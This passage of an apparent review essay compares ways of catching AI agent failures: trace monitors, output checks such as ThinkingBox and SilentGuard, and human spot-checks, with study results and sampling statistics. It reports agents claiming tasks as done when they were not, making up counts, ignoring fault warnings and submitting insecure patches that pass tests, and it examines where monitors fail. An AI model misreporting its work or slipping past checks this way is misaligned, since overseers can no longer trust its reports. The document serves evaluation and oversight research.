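The same division appeared in traces from another project. Dubey ran the monitor on 604 of the 1,000 artificial traces in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which are labelled safe or unsafe. It detected 50.8% of the unsafe runs in which the agent took a risky step without enough confirmation or consent, and 47.3% of those in which the agent trusted a tool's output without checking it, but only 3.8% of those in which the agent gave false or misleading information. Dubey says the monitor catches what the agent does and misses what it says. ATBench is a safety benchmark and includes planted attacks, so these rates may not hold for ordinary mistakes, but the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

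The monitors scored worse on failures that nobody planted. Dubey ran an agent 30 times with the model set to give more random output, and 11 runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without delivering anything, in three it made up a count, and in one it included material that its sources did not support. The monitors had an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 11 failures, these scores are too uncertain to show that the monitors were worse than guessing. Even after Dubey recalibrated the monitor for the more random setting, it flagged 36% of the healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven runs in which the agent delivered nothing, with no false alarms.

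The monitor did better in a later comparison at the agent's normal setting. It caught 54% of failed runs, leaving a blind share of 46%, and flagged 11 of 63 correct runs, a false-alarm rate of 17%.

Calibration explains some of the variation. When Dubey fitted the monitor to one model's runs and applied it to another model's runs on the same tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on the second model's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A company that changes its model, tools or even sampling settings would therefore need a new set of runs that it knows to be good. Refitting takes seconds, but confirming that the runs are good may take much longer.

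### Whether the warning comes in time

An early alarm helps only if it separates the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that high scores in failure prediction often reflect differences in difficulty between tasks instead.

They give an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run could assign a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC over all 20 runs would be high, at 0.90, but within either task it would be exactly 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score. An operator could use this predictor to decide which requests to send to a person from the start,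 but not to decide whether to stop a run in progress.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same effect in large collections of repeated runs, most of them on programming tasks. On one collection, a predictor that knew only how often each agent failed at each task had an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks and, necessarily, 0.50 within them. Monitors that read the first few steps of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. The researchers also tested Dubey's released monitor. Its AUROC across tasks was between 0.44 and 0.55 over the first thirty steps. Its AUROC within tasks rose to between 0.55 and 0.57 later in the run.

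They then simulated early stopping with a fixed computing budget. Stopping flagged runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold is for saving computing, not for preventing harm. A shop that pauses a run so that a clerk can approve a refund loses perhaps a minute on a false alarm, so it could use a weaker signal. But a monitor with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 would be little better than chance at choosing which refunds to pause.

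The tests did not include Huang and colleagues' monitor. Its recall figures come from runs of many different tasks, so some of its success may also reflect task difficulty. The signal gets stronger later in a run and is stronger for weak agents. Across 17 models in one collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, but if the pattern holds, monitors of this kind will become less useful as agents improve.

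Many failures also leave little time for a warning. Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, another project's collection of agent runs, in which 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. The monitor's running sum needs several odd steps to build up, and it detected none of these failures. It detected 51% of failures where at least nine steps remained, but only 7% of failures were that slow. Overall, it caught 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, which is about what flagging 5% of runs at random would achieve.

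Other failures contain no harmful step to prevent. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed tau-bench runs to find the action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. They found such an action in 66 runs, or 11%. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer over to a person while the task was still possible. The share ranged from about 2% in retail tasks to nearly 40% in airline tasks. So the argument about preventing damage is strongest where agents can take actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a flight. For an agent that mostly fails by giving up, the monitor needs to flag unfinished tasks, which it can do at the end of the run.

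### What simple rules miss

Written rules avoid the calibration problem, but they can look more effective than they are. Gurram tested a monitor that withholds the agent's answer if the run has a second tool error or the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

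However, any monitor that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones. Gurram therefore compared the monitor with withholding the same number of answers at random, which would have lowered the share to 37.1%. Most of the improvement came from answering less often.

Those figures rely on a crude text comparison. When Gurram rescored the runs with a program that checks the tool calls and values, the small advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld 186 answers on tasks the program could score. The agent got 100 of those tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor, whereas withholding 186 answers at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference is due to variation between runs, but nothing suggests that the monitor was picking out wrong answers.

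The number rule also wrongly treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures, which better code could fix. The error rule has a more fundamental problem because it depends on the agent making clumsy mistakes, such as malformed calls. Those largely disappeared once the harness showed the model which parameters each tool accepts, and the rule then acted on only 2.7% of traces.

Ye and Lin's rules have a different gap. They check whether the agent used its tools, but not whether it used them on the right document. To test this, the researchers gave agents either empty results or the datasheet of a different component. In 100 such runs the agents gave only 8 answers, all of them wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said, including one that gave a motor driver's temperature range in reply to a question about a light sensor. Neither rule can flag such a run,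 because the agent did open, read and search a datasheet. It is somewhat reassuring that the agents answered so rarely, but the substitutions were crude. An agent would have much more trouble noticing that it had the datasheet for a neighbouring version of the same sensor.

### The case for richer telemetry

Defenders of monitoring can reply that these monitors received too little data. Telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, can include much more than tool names and timings.

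Naagarajan and Streif provide some support for monitoring the process. They recorded the activations of an agent's model, meaning the numbers inside the network, just before it chose each action. They used successful runs to work out what these numbers normally look like, then scored each new run by its most unusual step. On tau-bench, this method had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in a run and 0.670 for detecting repeated actions.

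The extra data improved only slightly on a step count. When the researchers excluded every run with a tool error, leaving the failures that matter most here, the figure for activations fell to 0.624 (margin of error about ±0.1). Operators can also record activations only if they run the model themselves, and many companies use a model through another firm's service. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare.

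Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried activations, on programming tasks, and found almost no early signal, with an average within-task AUROC of about 0.51 for both models they tested. The two results are compatible because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked only at the start of each run and compared attempts at the same task, while Naagarajan and Streif scored whole runs across different tasks.

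Another option is to record more of what the tools return. When Dubey added features that compare tool results with the request, detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59%. The improvement depends on the corruption being detectable in the text. Dubey considers a wrong but well-formed number undetectable from telemetry alone and uses an external reference to find it.

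## The case for checking the result

Output verification compares the agent's result with what the task required, a standard that the trace does not contain. How the agent reached the result matters less, because many tasks can be done in more than one acceptable way.

Anthropic found that tests that require specific tool calls in a fixed order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers did not foresee. Its guide recommends grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks. A test of the path can also be too lenient, and would pass the misdirected refund.

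### A hotel booking checked against its record

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who asks an agent to add a quiet room request to a hotel booking. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. The customer finds out at check-in. This is a false success, a failed run that the agent reports as complete.

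Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks, to catch such cases. The quiet-room test works as follows.

1. ThinkingBox loads the starting records: a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
2. It opens an isolated session with freshly started tools, so that nothing from an earlier attempt can affect the outcome.
3. The agent works on the request. A second language model plays the customer and gives the booking number and the exact preference only if the agent asks.
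4. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox collects the final records through a channel that the agent cannot use.
5. It computes a hash of those records, a short code that changes if the data changes, and compares it with the hash of the required records. In the required records, the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved with the right resolution code.
6. An LLM judge answers one narrow question: did the reply say that the preference is subject to availability?

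The last requirement needs a judge because it is not stored in any record and an agent can phrase it in many ways. The other requirements are checked by comparing data, so a confident reply cannot affect the result. An agent that reads the ticket first, skips an unnecessary lookup or retries after a brief error can still pass. Microsoft contrasts this with a test that lists four tool calls in order, which it calls brittle.

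A test that compares more of the final state can catch more errors. Microsoft also shows a version that checks only three fields: the special request, the ticket's status and its resolution. That version would pass an agent that added the request but also changed the arrival date, whereas the hash would reveal the change. In the refund example, a full comparison would find two errors, a missing refund on the lamp order and a mistaken one on the fan order.

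Tests also differ in whether they read the final state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments for agents, notes that several well-known benchmarks inspect the state after the run. MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, instead grades a change to a record from the request the agent sent, without reading the record afterwards. Such a grader cannot detect when a system accepts a request but stores nothing.

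Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 65% of its attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks, or 25%. Passing a test before launch is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle a particular customer's booking correctly, so operators have reason to check live runs too. But ThinkingBox can compare final records only because someone wrote down the required ones in advance. Operators are unlikely to have these for live requests, since a company that already had the correct final records would have little need for an agent to produce them.

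### Recomputing the answer

Some checks work without a stored answer. Dubey added two such checks to the statistical monitor described earlier. One recomputes any total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. The other checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. Both are ordinary code and don't need a threshold or data from healthy runs.

Suppose a user asks for the combined value of four invoices. If the agent looks up all four but adds them wrongly, the first check fails. If it looks up three and adds those correctly, the first check passes and the second fails.

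Dubey compared the checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs. The comparison favoured the checks because Dubey had written them after studying failures in those runs. Dubey therefore collected another 120 runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged.

| Method and runs | Failures caught | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor, original runs | 54% | 11 of 63 |
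| Totals check, original runs | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required calls, original runs | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals check, new runs | 54% | 0 of 64 |
| Totals and required calls, new runs | 93% | 0 of 64 |

The small drop on new runs suggests that the checks were not merely fitted to the old ones. They raised no false alarms on the 64 correct runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent, but that is clearly lower than the monitor's 17%.

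These checks are closer to trace monitoring than their name suggests. They read the tool calls and results in the trace, and a content monitor could run the same code. Unlike Dubey's statistical monitor, which compares the run with normal behaviour, they test the answer against the task. The required-calls check also needs someone to specify which calls each kind of request requires. That is easy for a fixed task such as adding up invoices and much harder for an open-ended customer complaint.

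A check at the end of a run can still let the agent correct an error before it delivers its answer. Dubey returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of 55 wrong runs, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Over all 120 runs, this repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not break any correct runs. The method suits agents that only gather information, because going back a step in the conversation does not undo actions such as payments.

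Recomputing a total cannot reveal that the underlying data were wrong. In Kaynar and colleagues' example, the totals check would accept the $32,000 computed from half a sales table. Dubey tried a third check, which tests whether a tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs with corrupted content. But it would miss half a table of valid rows or a plausible wrong number, because both have a normal form.

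### Testing whether the service answered the request

Dip and colleagues address part of this gap by sending extra queries to the service. Their method, SilentGuard, checks invariants, which are relationships that must hold whenever a service works correctly. It can detect a broken invariant without having the correct answer.

The main invariant concerns counts. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many liver samples are frozen. Every liver sample is either frozen or not, so the two counts must add up to the number of liver samples:

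*N*(liver and frozen) + *N*(liver and not frozen) = *N*(liver).

The harness sends the second and third queries itself. In this invented example, the faulty service ignores the storage filter.

| Query | Working service | Faulty service |
|---|---|---|
| Liver and frozen | 50 | 120 |
| Liver and not frozen | 70 | 120 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| Liver | 120 | 120 |

The faulty service's first answer, 120, looks plausible and arrives with a success code. The sum of 240 proves that something is wrong, but it does not show that the correct count is 50. If a request has several filters, SilentGuard repeats the test for each one. For lists, it checks that every returned record meets the filter, no record appears twice, and the length matches the reported total. It also rejects a request that uses a parameter missing from the service's published documentation.

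When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the original call once. If the new result also fails an exact invariant, the harness withholds it. SilentGuard also uses rules learned from normal responses, such as the usual type of a field. These rules can be wrong, so a result that breaks one still reaches the agent, with a warning.

Withholding a suspect count prevented more wrong answers than warning the agent about it. In the experiment where unguarded agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs, a warning from the count check lowered that only to 70.1%. The agents often noticed the warning and reported the number anyway. Also allowing the agents to say that they could not determine the count reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, with large differences between models. When the harness withheld the number, 1.7% of answers were wrong. A verifier that only informs the agent may therefore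 prevent very few wrong answers, even if it detects faults very well.

The drawback is that users often get no answer. Under these faults, SilentGuard ended with "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because most calls to a normal service have no fault. Dip and colleagues combined their results for faulted and fault-free runs to estimate the outcome if a quarter of runs had a fault.

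| At a 25% fault rate | Tasks answered | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

Out of 100 tasks, the unguarded agents would give about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, they would give about 64 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Losing about four right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones is a good trade for most research or business questions.

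These figures apply to faults that break the invariant. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran SilentGuard on them without a language model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%. One new fault made the service match word stems too broadly, but consistently, so the counts still added up and SilentGuard released all 32 wrong answers. Another fault affected the test queries more than the original query, so SilentGuard withheld 27 correct answers.

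Similar silent faults occur in real services. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services, and 11 returned a success code for at least one faulty request without answering it as sent. In tests on nine real services, the researchers gave agents documentation with one misnamed filter. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the request with the published list of parameters. That check stops a bad call before it runs, so the agent can correct it instead of giving up.

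SilentGuard tests whether a response answers the request that was sent, so it cannot detect when the agent sent the wrong request. If the agent forgets the storage filter, the catalogue will correctly report 120 liver samples, and every invariant will hold. Similarly, the refund tool refunded order A-2014 exactly as the agent asked.

### Passing tests with defective code

A verifier can enforce only the requirements someone has specified. This limit is easiest to study in software, where programmers routinely test code by running it. A coding agent produces a patch (a set of changes to existing code), and the tests determine whether it counts as a success.

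*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes several ways an incorrect fix can pass a test that reproduces a bug. The fix may handle one type of input and leave the same bug in the others, or contain a shortcut for the exact value in the test. If the test only checks that the old wrong text has disappeared, a fix that produces different wrong text will also pass.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for patches that work but are insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks asked for a secure version of insecure code, and others asked for a repair of a known weakness in a real project. The researchers applied four levels of checking to each result:

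- whether the code was valid Python,
- whether it passed the available functional checks,
- whether a security scanner found a serious weakness, and
- whether a scoring rule suggested that an attacker could exploit it.

Of 1,030 valid runs, 252 passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the others. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 170 of them as insecure. In 82 of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 52 it had introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it had added a protection that an attacker could get around.

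In one case, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. Some of the agent systems included a reviewer model that checked the others' work, but in the confirmed cases, the reviewers rarely flagged the weakness.

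Bai and colleagues show that ordinary tests can pass a patch that fails to do what the user asked for. Their study does not establish that 17% of agent patches are insecure, because they chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular weaknesses and used one older model. They also reviewed only patches that the scanner or the scoring rule had flagged, so they may have missed other insecure patches.

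Human reviewers also reject much of the code that passes tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

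For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some rejections were for poor style, which does not make a result wrong. Others were because the patch failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the share of defective patches is below half but well above zero. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

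### When the agent writes its own tests

Newer agents often write and run tests to check their work before they finish, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such tests are. Ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in stages. At each stage, the agent received new written requirements and extended its own earlier code. The researchers then ran hidden tests without telling the agent the result.

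The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. An operator who relied on the agent's own tests would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the code was right.

Better coverage helped only a little. When an agent's tests addressed every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. The researchers examined 60 stages where such tests passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the first expectation the code failed to meet was explicit in the written requirements, and the agent had tested the right feature but expected the wrong behaviour from it.

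A test can also be correct but cover too little of the work. Of 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for the last stage, 69 failed when the researchers tested the whole feature. In those 69 runs, the latest addition worked, but something the agent had built earlier did not.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Checking the result also fails if the required result is wrong. Gurram, whose experiment swapped one argument in a tool call, examined the reference tool calls stored with the benchmark's tasks. The correct calls could be worked out from the request in 945 tasks, and in 360 of those (38%) the stored calls contradicted the request.

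The cause was the software that generated the tasks. It sometimes chose one random value for the request and another for the reference, so the user might ask about one product while the reference named a different one. It also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock" and sometimes stored the same placeholder call regardless of the request.

Gurram rebuilt the references from the requests, using the simulated tools to work out details the requests didn't state, such as which of two products was cheaper. The agents' accuracy was 46.8% with the rebuilt references and would have been 27.5% with the stored ones. Errors in the stored references would therefore have caused many of the apparent agent failures.

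People who grade against a faulty reference can make the same mistake. In four cases, an agent correctly declined to book an occupied calendar slot or to cancel an event that did not exist. Three human graders used a reference written as if the action had taken place, and in each case most of them marked the agent wrong.

Professional benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, after an audit that it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Experienced engineers found that 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review assisted by AI agents found 200. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the task never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete fixes because they covered too little. The engineers identified low coverage as the main problem in 9.4%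 of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

A check with a faulty specification thus raises false alarms as well as missing failures. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 for not matching 96.124991…. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after its staff fixed such problems and ran the model in a less restrictive harness.

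### Better specifications and checks from past failures

Supporters of verification reply that people can fix these faults. Anthropic's guide suggests writing each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result. It also recommends preparing a reference solution and confirming that the solution passes every check. This would expose a test that rejects all correct work, but not one that accepts incorrect work.

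Developers can find tests that are too lenient by deliberately producing wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a language model to add subtle faults to a correct patch so that the faulty version still passes the original tests. Each faulty version reveals something the tests don't cover, which developers can then add. The method requires a known correct patch, which is available in a benchmark but not to a company whose agent is working on a new request.

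Extra tests can find many faults without rejecting much good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a study of 638 patches for bugs in Java programs. Automatically generated tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled as wrong and 16 of the 257 labelled as correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those 16 patches were wrong after all, so only six were false alarms.

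Teams can also base checks on past failures. Anthropic advises turning problems reported by users into test cases and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a good start. Dubey developed checks by studying failed runs, and they caught nearly as many failures on new tasks as on the old ones. But the new tasks were of the same kind, and agents tended to make the same kinds of mistake on them. SilentGuard left far more wrong answers when Dip and colleagues tested it on newly invented faults. Checks based on past failures seem to work well against repeated mistakes but less reliably against new ones.

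After discovering the misdirected refund, the shop could require that the refunded item match the one in the customer's complaint. This check would catch the next agent that confuses a lamp with a fan, but not one that refunds the right lamp to a card the customer has since closed.

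## The case for spot-checks by people

Spot-checks by people can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The shop can write a rule about closed cards only after someone has thought of the problem, but a clerk who reads the finished run may notice it without a rule, perhaps because the customer mentioned that her bank had just sent her a new card. Reviewing a random sample of runs is also the most direct way to estimate how many errors the automated checks miss.

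In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents that ran X-ray experiments and analysed the results. The agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs, while the person often caught problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at plots of the data. In each of three experiments, only 8 to 18% of all corrections came from the person catching another participant's mistake, so the person's checks added to the agents' own but could not have replaced them.

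### Why the sample must include unflagged runs

To estimate the blind share, the share of wrong results that the monitor misses, people have to review some of the runs it didn't flag. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, reviewers who read only the 150 flagged runs would find 60 wrong results. They would learn that 40% of the alarms are justified, but not how many of the other 850 runs are wrong. The blind share would be 40% if 40 of those runs are wrong, and 80% if 240 are.

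Doctors call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive first test get the definitive test, the first test appears to miss fewer cases than it really does. One remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of patients who tested negative, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The sample must be large enough to include some missed cases.

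Suppose the shop reviews all 150 flagged runs and a random 200 of the 850 unflagged ones. If perfect reviewers find 9 wrong results among the 200, the estimated residual error rate is 4.5%, or about 38 of the 850 runs. The estimated blind share is then 38 out of 98, or 39%. The 95% confidence interval for the residual error rate is about 2.4% to 8.3%, so the blind share could be anywhere from about 25% to 54%.

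Lawyers face the same difficulty when they search large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They measure success by recall, the share of relevant documents found, which corresponds to one minus the blind share. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise vendors who present a random sample of 385 documents as accurate to within 5 percentage points, or one of 2,400 as accurate to within 2. The margin of error for recall is several times larger. Such a sample may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee that the search succeeded.

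Reviewing unflagged cases can help even if the automated check works very well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checking in the American food-assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. When AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 27. The weaker AI with ordinary review did better than the stronger AI alone because ordinary review could catch errors the AI was unable to detect. The size of this advantage depends on how many such errors the simulation assumes.

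### How many runs to review

People already leave much of agents' work unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular software projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. An operator therefore needs to know how much a limited number of reviews can reveal.

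Let *p* be the share of runs that are wrong and *r* the chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong run. A randomly chosen review then finds an error with probability *pr* and finds none with probability 1 − *pr*. For *n* independent reviews,

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance when 2% of runs are wrong.

| Runs reviewed | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 60% |
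|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 150 | 95% | 84% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 97% |

To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the perfect reviewer must check 149 runs and the weaker one 249. The formula assumes a random sample. If a faulty software update causes all of a month's errors on one afternoon, checking 150 runs from another day will reveal none of them.

If a perfect reviewer finds no errors at all, the true error rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which *n* clean reviews in a row would have only a 5% chance:

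(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 150 clean reviews, up to 2% of runs could still be wrong. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *r* of errors, the bound rises to 3/(*nr*), or 3.3% for a reviewer who catches 60%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

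Small samples are particularly weak evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested an agent repeatedly on office tasks and recorded any damage. For tasks with no damage in 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate still extended to 37%. For tasks with no damage in 16 runs, it extended to 21%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same reasoning to work out when people can stop checking AI drafts. In one example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find a mistake and ten to repair it, while a missed mistake takes up ten hours later. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this level, a checker would have to review 352 drafts and find no mistakes.

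In Lijo's model, the detection rate also depends on the time spent on each draft. With an average search time of five minutes, a checker finds 63% of mistakes in five minutes and 86% in ten. An operator with a fixed number of staff hours must therefore choose between reading more runs and reading each one more carefully.

### Reviewing more where mistakes cost more

A simple random sample of runs mostly contains routine work. In a stratified sample, the operator divides the runs into groups and samples each one separately, so that high-stakes actions get more attention. For example, if an agent completes 10,000 runs in a month, people might review 100 from each of three groups.

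| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated wrong runs in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments | 500 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Account changes | 2,500 | 100 | 3 | 75 |
| Answers to questions | 7,000 | 100 | 1 | 70 |

The reviewers found 9 errors in 300 runs, but the overall error rate is not 3%, because the sample contains far more large payments than the month's work did. To correct for this, the operator multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all runs and adds up the results:

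0.05 × 5% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.70 × 1% = 1.7%.

A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 15 large payments, too few to say much about them. The disadvantage of stratifying this way is that the one error found among the answers to questions counts as 70 runs in the overall estimate. That estimate would have been 1.0% if the reviewers had happened to find no errors there, and 2.4% if they had found two.

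A monitor's alarms can also define the groups, as in the earlier sample of 150 flagged and 200 unflagged runs. A lightweight text classifier that flags suspicious runs can define them too, as long as people also review a random share of the runs it doesn't flag.

### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

These calculations assume that someone can tell whether a run is wrong. Operators often test this by having several people review the same runs and measuring how much they agree. Gurram's experiment with swapped arguments gives a reason not to rely on that agreement.

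Three annotators labelled 100 of the altered runs as correct or incorrect, and all three gave the same label in 91 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.877, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gurram compared the majority's labels with the verdicts of the scoring program, which replays the tools to determine the correct values. The label and the verdict differed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could score. The replayed tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

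In 13 of the 18 cases, the annotators accepted a run that the program marked wrong. Often the agent had run no tool and had just described a plausible result. The annotators had little chance of noticing, because they had only the same vague task descriptions as the study's LLM judges. They agreed closely because they all lacked the same information.

The test somewhat favours the program, which was built around the replayed results, and Gurram adjudicated only the disagreements. Even so, the test is strong evidence that agreement among reviewers cannot be used as a measure of accuracy.

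### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Recent experiments with web agents gave reviewers better evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that looks up information on websites. In one study, 12 people used three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a later study, another 12 people used either the ordinary trace or a new display that linked the list to the trace.

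In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people an agent's answers and asked them to correct any that were wrong. HANSEL let participants work directly in copies of the web pages the agent had relied on, with the agent's filters and searches preserved. The comparison display gave them the trace and ordinary links.

| Study and display | Wrong answers caught or corrected | Correct answers accepted |
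|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Same study, citations | 52% | 83% |
| Same study, requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |
| Later study, ordinary trace | 54% | 92% |
| Later study, new display | 54% | 100% |
| Zhang, Hwang and Nam, trace and links | 61% | 89% |
| Same study, HANSEL | 68% | 96% |

Reviewers missed between a third and three fifths of the wrong answers, even though they had access to the trace and had been asked to judge it. The differences between displays are uncertain because there were so few participants and because the first study used different tasks for each of its three displays.

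People are especially likely to miss defects when nothing signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but often missed defects that passed them, while remaining confident in the code. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. This weakens the case for spot-checks where they are most needed, in runs without visible errors, which a status monitor also misses.

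Reviewers may miss an even larger share of errors in everyday work. At least half of the answers in the web-agent experiments were wrong, whereas a reviewer of a good agent might see one error in fifty runs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping reviewers vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

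Experts can miss most errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses improved results only modestly.

However, human review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch because reviewers can compare the note with what was said. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

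### What might raise the detection rate

Better displays save time more reliably than they improve accuracy. HANSEL cut the average time for a correct review from 168 to 130 seconds, but its higher accuracy was not statistically significant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display raised overall accuracy from 73% to 77%. Reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from recognizing more of the correct answers as correct.

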